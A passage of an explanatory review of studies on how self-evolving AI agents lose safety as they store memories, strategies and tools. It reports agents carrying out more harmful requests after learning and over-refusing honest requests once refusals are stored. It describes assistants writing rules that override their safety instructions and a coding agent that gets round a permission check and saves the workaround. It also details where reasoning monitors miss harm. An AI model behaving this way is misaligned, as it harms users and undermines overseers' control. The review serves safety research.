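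In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of biased feedback from the effect of misleading memories. They gave nine models a memory store that mixed correct and misleading entries, then asked three related questions in a row and saved each answer to the store. In one version, another model played a user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. On 108 sets of advice questions, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 76% in the first round to 86% in the third with this feedback, but stayed at about 76% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 66% to 80% with the feedback and fell from 67% to 55% without it.

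The starting rates are high because the researchers planted the misleading entries. With no memory, Gemini gave unsafe answers to only 21% to 32% of the questions, depending on the round. Memory mattered much less in the other half of the benchmark, where agents had to use tools. Qwen3-32B failed 77% to 89% of those tests with memory and 78% to 89% without it.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

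In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of a drift towards acting. They built memories for seven models using only harmless tasks, then tested whether the agents would carry out harmful ones. For the main comparison they used Agent Workflow Memory, described earlier, which stores routines from past runs. The web agents learned from WebArena and the household agents from 269 simulated chores.

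The table shows the percentage of safety tests each agent failed before and after receiving the memories. The browser tests were 100 harmful tasks, such as creating a fake identity. The web-tool tests covered 657 risky situations, and the household tests were 269 hazardous instructions.

| Model | Browser | Web tools | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
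| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these changes are small, and Claude's increase of only six tasks on the browser tests could be luck. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

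The results were similar with ReasoningBank, which adds new strategies as the agent works. Failures rose early, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's failure rate on the web-tool tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Retrieving more memories per task also made agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless by itself.

Long prompts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with equally long additions to the agent's instructions. GPT-4o then failed 38% of the browser tests, compared with 37% originally and 51% with ReasoningBank. Claude failed 17%, the same as originally, and 22% with memory. This suggests that the content of the memories, rather than their length, caused the additional failures. However, the added instructions included clarifications and constraints,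 which may have made the agents more careful. In the household tests, two of the five models failed less often with the longer instructions than originally.

In the experiment described earlier, replacing ReasoningBank's lessons with meaningless symbols hardly affected agents' success. Both findings could be true if a list of past successes encourages an agent to act even when the agent ignores the details. Testing the safety of agents with scrambled lessons would help to check this explanation, but neither study did that.

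Three annotators examined the cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on the browser tests, they blamed general instructions for completing tasks in 50% of cases. In another 45%, the memory described an action that is harmless in some situations and dangerous in others, such as lighting a flame. In the last 5%, the memory had only helped the agent produce output in the right format. This was more common in the household tests, at 26% for GPT-4o and 39% for Claude. In those cases the agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't complete the task, so part of the increase in unsafe responses on the household tests reflects greater competence.

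### Adding refusals to memory

A deployed agent will also receive some harmful requests, and what it stores about them affects how safely it behaves later. Zhao and colleagues mixed experience from 50 harmful tasks into the memories of four models. When the memories recorded only cases where the agent had carried out the harmful task, its safety kept getting worse. The agent carried out far fewer harmful requests when its memory included refusals, either alone or alongside those cases.

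The refusals also made GPT-4o less successful on harmless tasks, apparently because it refused some of them, a problem called over-refusal. A few lessons about rejecting fraudulent claims could similarly lead the refund agent to refuse honest customers whose tickets look similar to fraudulent ones. The shop can't judge safety only by how often the agent refuses, so it needs to test the agent on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

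### Less caution from better code

Learning to write better code can also weaken an agent's refusals. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies. Before learning, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful programs and carried out 0.6%. With its strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%, so its willingness to try grew more than its success rate did.

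Safety can also weaken when a system searches for a better configuration without storing lessons. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding pipeline, judging each version only by how well it solved ordinary programming problems. The winning version generated three answers and picked the best one. It carried out 83.1% of harmful requests, compared with 54.4% for the original, although nothing in its design looked dangerous. The selection step tended to prefer the most complete answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

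### When the agent receives only correct verdicts

Zhao and colleagues' agents judged their own work, and many of Shao and colleagues' agents saw biased ratings. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the shop's ideal, in which agents learned only whether each answer was right, and this feedback was always correct. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-32B and worked on harmless problems in science, maths, coding and tool use. The researchers then froze the agents' memory and tested them for safety, privacy, fairness, truthfulness and robustness.

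With ReasoningBank, the combined score fell in all eight pairings of model and subject, but five of the drops were smaller than two points. The largest drop was for GPT-5.2 on tool use, from 75.8% with an empty store to 58.1%. This agent also solved fewer of the tool tasks with memory (44.8%) than without it (48.6%). Dynamic Cheatsheet, however, raised the score on science by six to seven points with both models. Accurate verdicts therefore don't prevent the problem, but the harm depends heavily on the memory system and the kind of work.

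### Newer models and real products

All these experiments took place in simulations, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier. Models also did much of the grading. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade every safety test and report that its judgements agreed closely with people's.

In *SEABench* (September 2026), Das, Viswanathan and colleagues tested a personal assistant that ran on one of three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 or Kimi K2.5. The assistant had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and medical records. It handled ordinary requests, received feedback on whether it had completed them, and could change its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then stopped the learning and gave it new tasks that it could complete either safely or unsafely.

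Across 720 tests, the assistants that had learned completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that hadn't. The learning assistants behaved unsafely in 43.9% of tests, while the copies never did. The copies' zero rate is misleading because the researchers had searched for tests that the copy passed and the learning assistant failed, rewriting each one up to five times.

The results for all the drafts are more informative, with the learning assistants behaving unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies in 833 (24%). Since these drafts also came from a search for failures, the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. But it is in the same direction as in the earlier results, so the problem persists in newer models. None of these experiments used an agent running on a GPT-6 model, so the size of the effect on the strongest current models is unknown.

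There is no comparable evidence from deployed products. The GPT-4o episode described earlier shows that user ratings can favour harmful behaviour, but it involved a weight update. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) discuss an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which a connection meant for downloading software packages became a route to the internet. They call this an adjacent case because it doesn't show that an agent became unsafe by updating its own memory or tools. Such failures might be hard to recognise. If the refund agent paid a fraudulent claim, staff could easily treat it as an ordinary mistake and never look for the lessons that led to it.

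### Measuring safety separately from success

A stricter success threshold can't separate two changes that have the same success rate. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game in which an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing some sushi. Four candidate programs all earned 50 points in five steps, but two of them knocked the sushi out of place. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) likewise reports that accepting fewer changes made visible setbacks rarer but didn't make the evaluations more accurate.

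For each proposed change, DoppelVet looks for an alternative that gets the same success score but behaves differently. It runs both from the same starting point and uses a model to judge which is less safe. It presents the pair in both orders because order can affect the judgment. The system then accepts the change, rejects it, or leaves the agent as it was. In simple games, over ten rounds of changes, safety got worse at some point in 0.4% of runs with this check, down from 30.4%. DoppelVet still accepted about 90% of the safe changes.

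The benefit was much smaller in simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. Agents broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations when DoppelVet chose their memories, compared with 40 when the ordinary check did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The shop could use a simpler version of the idea by expanding the safety tests described earlier to include harmless requests that look suspicious. It would then reject any change that makes the system do clearly worse on either these requests or the original ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* suggests another useful measure, the share of accepted changes that later cause a violation or a wrong action in tests the system hasn't seen.

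### How well warnings and monitors work

The table shows the percentage of unsafe results with and without several other safeguards. The coding test comes from Shao and colleagues, the advice questions from Xie and colleagues, the tool-use tests from Cheng and colleagues, and the assistant tests from Das and colleagues. Because the tests differ, the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Safeguard | Test | Without | With |
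|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that memories are only for reference | Harmful coding requests | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Add safety guidelines to the prompt | Advice questions, biased feedback | 85.5 | 69.6 |
| Let the agent correct memories and search the web | Advice questions, biased feedback | 85.5 | 49.9 |
| Consider safety when writing memories | Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 41.9 | 33.5 |
| Add an outside safety guard | Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 41.9 | 26.5 |
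| Monitor the agent's written reasoning | Assistant tests, Kimi K2.5 | 41.1 | 12.0 |

Every safeguard helped, but the coding agent was still far above its original 0.6%. The guidelines and the correction tool helped Xie and colleagues' agents less when they had to use tools, lowering unsafe results from 90% to only 87% and 82%, respectively. The outside guard can also reduce success. With Qwen3-32B, it lowered the success rate on the tool tasks from 62.4% to 52.2%.

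The reasoning monitor looked for unresolved risks in what the agent wrote before acting. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools. A faulty tool can do harm while the agent's reasoning looks normal. The monitor also needs access to the full reasoning, which Grok 4.3, for example, doesn't provide.

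### Limits the agent can't rewrite

Das and colleagues found that when an assistant wrote itself a rule containing words such as "always", it often followed that rule instead of the safety instructions at the top of its prompt. One assistant created a tool that made hiding sensitive details optional, though it should have been the default.

This is another reason to enforce the most important limits in code that the agent can't edit. For example, the payment tool could refuse to send money to any card other than the one used for the order. None of these studies tested such a limit separately, but a lesson can't override it as long as the agent has no other way to pay. The limit would prevent only harms the shop had thought of, and it wouldn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address in a message.

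The results on refusals suggest keeping a balanced store, but nobody has found the right balance. The shop could store similar cases in pairs, such as a fraudulent claim for a missing parcel and an honest one, with a note on what distinguishes them. It could also retrieve fewer memories per ticket and check how this affects both safety and success.

### Reviewing changes by what they allow

Staff can't read every lesson, but the shop can sort lessons by the harm they could do. Automatic tests could be enough for a lesson about where to find the delivery date. Any change that lets the agent skip a confirmation, pay more money, share data with someone new, or use a new tool should require staff approval.

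Changes to tools probably deserve the most attention. In *SEABench*'s selected tests, assistants that had changed their tools behaved unsafely 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those that had changed their instructions and 37% for memory. A tool's danger can be hard to notice when the tool leads to success. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check, scores highly on the task, and saves the workaround as a reusable skill.

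Chen and colleagues argue that an agent must remain safe after every update, and that it may not apply a lesson more widely just because the lesson helped in one case. Suppose the refund agent skips an identity check because a staff member has already confirmed who the customer is. The ticket goes well, and the agent stores "skip the identity check for urgent refunds". Later it combines this with other lessons into "process urgent refunds immediately". Each rewrite removed a condition that had made the original decision safe. A reviewer should compare each new rule with the original ticket to see whether the rule keeps the conditions that applied there and whether it gives the agent any new permission.

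The shop should also compare each version with the launch version, as well as last month's. Suppose that at launch the agent carries out 20% of the harmful requests in a set of 300, and each monthly update adds one percentage point. Each monthly change would be too small to distinguish from chance. After a year the rate would be 32%, and a comparison with the launch version would clearly show the increase.
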